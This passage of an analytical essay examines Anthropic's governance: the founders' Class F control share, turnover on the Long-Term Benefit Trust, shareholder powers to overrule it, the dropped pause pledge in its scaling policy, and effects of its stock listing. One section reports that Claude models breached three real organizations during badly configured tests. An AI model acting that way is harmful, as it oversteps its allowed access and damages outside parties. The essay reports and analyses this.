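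If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders' control therefore takes at least 540 days, or about 18 months, to expire. The cover of the registration statement confirms the 50.1 percent vote and who holds it, but the 90-day and 450-day periods come from Libnanews' account of the final prospectus. The September draft had the same three-founder threshold but counted "co-founders or their successors". If successors still count, they could keep this control after the founders are gone.

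Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders will decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. As long as the trust keeps its rights, a buyer with every Class A share could fill only three of the seven seats. Even if those rights ended, the buyer would need two annual elections to win a majority.

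How long the founders stay in control depends on how often they leave. Suppose that each has the same yearly chance of leaving, independently of the others, and that nobody replaces them. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, a given founder has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of still being there after ten years, and the chance that at least three of the seven remain is about 90 percent. If the yearly chance is 15 percent, those figures fall to about 20 percent and 14 percent. Control shared among seven people is therefore more durable than one person's control if departures are rare, but slightly less durable if they are common. The founders might also leave together, as they did at OpenAI.

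### The trust's changing membership

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company described five trustees who had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in its success. They would gain the power to elect more directors over time. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has reviewed the trust's influence, notes that Anthropic had promised it a board majority by September 2027. On April 14, 2026, the company announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

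By then most of the original trustees had left. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, left in December 2023, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano followed in April 2024. The terms of Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson ended in January 2026, when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July.

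Cuéllar was still a trustee in July but had left by October, reportedly to become an executive at Anthropic. The trustees own no stake in the company, but a trustee who might later want a job there has a reason not to oppose the people who could offer it. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reported that Stubbs, a physicist, filled one of the trust's two vacancies on October 21. The other members were Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization and chairs the trust. Only Shah had served since 2023. The trust is supposed to preserve the mission after the founders leave, but in three years it lost four of its five original members, while all seven founders were still at Anthropic.

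Turnover among trustees matters less if they choose successors who share their views. The trustees select new members in consultation with Anthropic, so the founders have some influence over the body that chooses most directors. After Christiano left, none of the trustees was known mainly for technical research on AI safety. thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees experienced at running institutions might quickly notice a misleading report to the board, but would probably need help judging whether a test result should delay a model.

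### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, explains that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could overrule the trustees. The required majority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. The designers said this power would protect investors from mistakes by the trustees, and wrote that Anthropic regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

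Critics feared that investors could use this power to remove the trust when it became inconvenient. Overruling the trust reportedly required 85 percent of the votes. Amazon and Google held large stakes, and an activist investor might have bought enough of the remaining shares to replace cautious managers with people who put profit first. Critics also asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement so outsiders could check its terms.

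The founders' share makes a takeover of that kind much harder. Google and Amazon now hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. If an 85 percent rule applied to general votes, the founders could block any change with their 50.1 percent of the vote. To pass a change, they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 percent of the Class A shareholders' votes.

thezvi's reading of the 2026 filing is more worrying for the trust's independence. He concludes that the founders and the employees can overrule the trust together. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each has pledged to charity, and they expire with the founders' share.

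A dispute like the one at OpenAI in November 2023 could then go differently. OpenAI's employees had no vote and could only threaten to leave. If the trust's four directors dismissed Amodei over a safety disagreement, Anthropic's employees could help the founders formally overrule the trust, and Amodei could return without the staff threatening to resign.

Tying votes to charity pledges may favor employees who care about more than money. A selfish employee gives up more of what they value by pledging than a generous one does, so a pledge works somewhat like education in Spence's model. But an employee who is generous toward a charity may not be ready to delay a model. Tying votes to pledges also gives more weight to early employees, who tend to have the most valuable shares and may be the most loyal to the founders.

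Anthropic has long argued that its structure makes a crisis like OpenAI's impossible. When investors and customers asked after Altman's dismissal whether the same could happen at Anthropic, its general counsel, Brian Israel, said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, whereas Anthropic's directors must take shareholders' interests into account. That duty may reassure an investor, but an observer concerned about safety might prefer a board that could dismiss the chief executive and make the decision last.

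If thezvi is right about the power to overrule the trust, the trust will be stronger after the founders leave than while they are there. Anthropic's restraint today is therefore mainly evidence about the founders. A forecast for the period after they leave should give more weight to who the trustees are and how they choose their successors.

### A pledge that its own makers withdrew

Anthropic has already ended a safety commitment without any of its founders leaving. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company tied its precautions to the abilities of its models and pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked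 a significant lead over a competitor.

The pledge had lasted about 29 months. Dario Amodei was chief executive throughout, and all seven founders were still at the company. Google's ban on AI weapons lasted more than six years, also under one chief executive, although Google had made that promise under pressure from its staff.

Anthropic's main reason for not stopping alone is that less careful rivals would overtake it, so stopping would achieve little. It took the same position in a blog post in June. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers joined an enforceable agreement. Later in the year, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place".

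Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the new policy among reasons to doubt Anthropic. In the list, which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces, he describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected to Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which he considered weaker because it had no binding rules on the use of models inside the company.

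Anthropic could have made the argument about rivals just as easily in 2023, when it made the pledge. The cost of keeping the pledge has changed much more since then. According to The Legal 500, Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026. This change resembles the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

A more sympathetic explanation is that the founders learned from events. In 2023 they could hope that competitors would make equally strict promises or that governments would require them. By 2026 neither had happened to the extent they might have wanted, and a founder who cared only about reducing risk could reasonably have concluded that pausing alone would do no good. The new policy is therefore weak evidence that the founders care less about safety, but strong evidence that outsiders cannot rely on a company to keep a voluntary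 promise when competition intensifies.

The change also makes it easier for a future leader to continue without adequate safeguards. Such a leader would previously have had to break or repeal a public promise, but now would need only to judge that Anthropic's lead was too small. The company makes that judgment itself, much as OpenAI decides whether a rival has triggered its promise of assistance.

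Two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview. That decision is consistent with the new policy, because Mythos appeared to be ahead of competing models. It would be more revealing if Anthropic held back a model while a competitor was selling one just as capable.

### What Amodei offered in Anthropic's defense

Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly choices. It included the Mythos delay, support for SB 53 (a California AI safety law), strict filtering of biological information, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and Anthropic's clash with the Defense Department. He also mentioned a contribution of 5 percent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

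The stock contribution, the easiest of these to price, was worth roughly $75 billion at the stock market listing's valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A later chief executive could not easily take it back, so it is a sunk cost in CSET's terms. But a gift to a fund does not make a model safer or require anyone to delay the next one. The biological filters are a better guide to product safety, although a successor could weaken them.

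Anthropic also told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could direct computing power toward research and safety. It gave up a market that several competitors had entered. The choice was also good business if the same computing power earned more elsewhere, and Anthropic has not had enough to meet demand for Claude.

### The pauses of August and the outside evaluators

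Anthropic paused some of its work in the summer of 2026 after its models caused harm outside the company. On July 30 it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. According to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks.

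These pauses, like OpenAI's that summer, followed a security failure that gave even a careless company reasons to stop. Anthropic's first explanation to Congress also counts against seeing them as purely cautious. The company wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the models had bad goals, but it later backed away from this claim.

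The pauses show that the new policy had not ruled out stopping work. But Anthropic paused particular tests and training tasks, not the development of its next model as a whole. It also had a practical reason to fix the tests before continuing, because badly isolated tests would keep producing breaches.

The board had also changed between February and August. The trust's appointees gained their majority in April and may have pressed for more caution. But the pauses came four months after that change and soon after the breaches were disclosed, so the breaches are the more likely cause. Outsiders cannot tell how much the directors contributed without board minutes or testimony.

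In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Amodei wanted them to have employee-like access so they could check safety practices and report incidents.

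With this commitment, the company gives up much less than it would with a pause, and competitors don't gain a lead. The commitment could still be more useful for judging persistence, because outsiders with good access might notice a change that the company did not announce. But a new leader could prevent this by quietly reducing the evaluators' access or replacing them.

The evaluators' independence matters too. Protos reported a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, receives money from organizations linked to an investor's holding in Anthropic. Protos had not verified the claim. METR says it accepts no funding from AI developers, although they give it free access to their models. METR has also questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, though it agreed that the risk was low.

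### What the listing changed

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The listing and a simultaneous private stock sale raised more than $107 billion. The private buyers, which included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, received Class N shares without general voting rights.

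Public investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but the listing has made it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders who think a public benefit corporation's directors have balanced its interests badly can sue only if they own at least 2 percent of its stock or, if the company is listed, $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing valuation, the requirement therefore fell from about $30 billion of stock to $2 million. SpaceX shareholders need about $53 billion of stock to sue on their company's behalf.

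In these lawsuits, investors might argue either that Anthropic gave up too much revenue for safety or that it neglected its public purpose. Directors who inform themselves and have no conflict of interest will usually win, because the law gives them wide discretion. Even an unsuccessful case could make internal documents public, as the testimony in *Musk v. Altman* did.

As at Meta, the founders bear only a small part of the loss from any delay they order, so a delay is weaker evidence of their caution. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that they owned about 10 percent of the company between them at the listing, and their stakes were roughly equal. Any four founders can direct the Class F share. If a delay cost the company $10 billion, four founders would together lose about $570 million. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their stock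 to charity, so about $114 million of that loss would fall on the four personally, though a founder who cares about those charities would count the rest too.

The founders sold about 23 million shares in the listing, a little over 1 percent of the roughly 1.7 billion they held in September. Some employees could sell from the first day, and others can sell in stages. Selling gives early staff the money to leave, so Anthropic could lose people who brought its safety disposition. Anthropic lists departures of senior people, competitive pressure and rapid growth among the risks to its mission and culture, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article in Greek.

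Anthropic's contracts for computing power may restrict its leaders more than its new shareholders do. finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's payment commitments at about $901 billion, of which $71 billion falls due within a year of September 30. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion. If a delay reduced sales, Anthropic would still owe these payments. It does have a cushion for the next few years, because it held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing raised more.

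The founders have not yet had to choose between a long delay and protecting the share price while a competitor was ready to take their customers. The trust has not publicly opposed them or removed a director. If it did, the employees' limited votes could decide whether its decision stood, and most of them joined after the founders made the choices that first earned Anthropic its reputation for caution.
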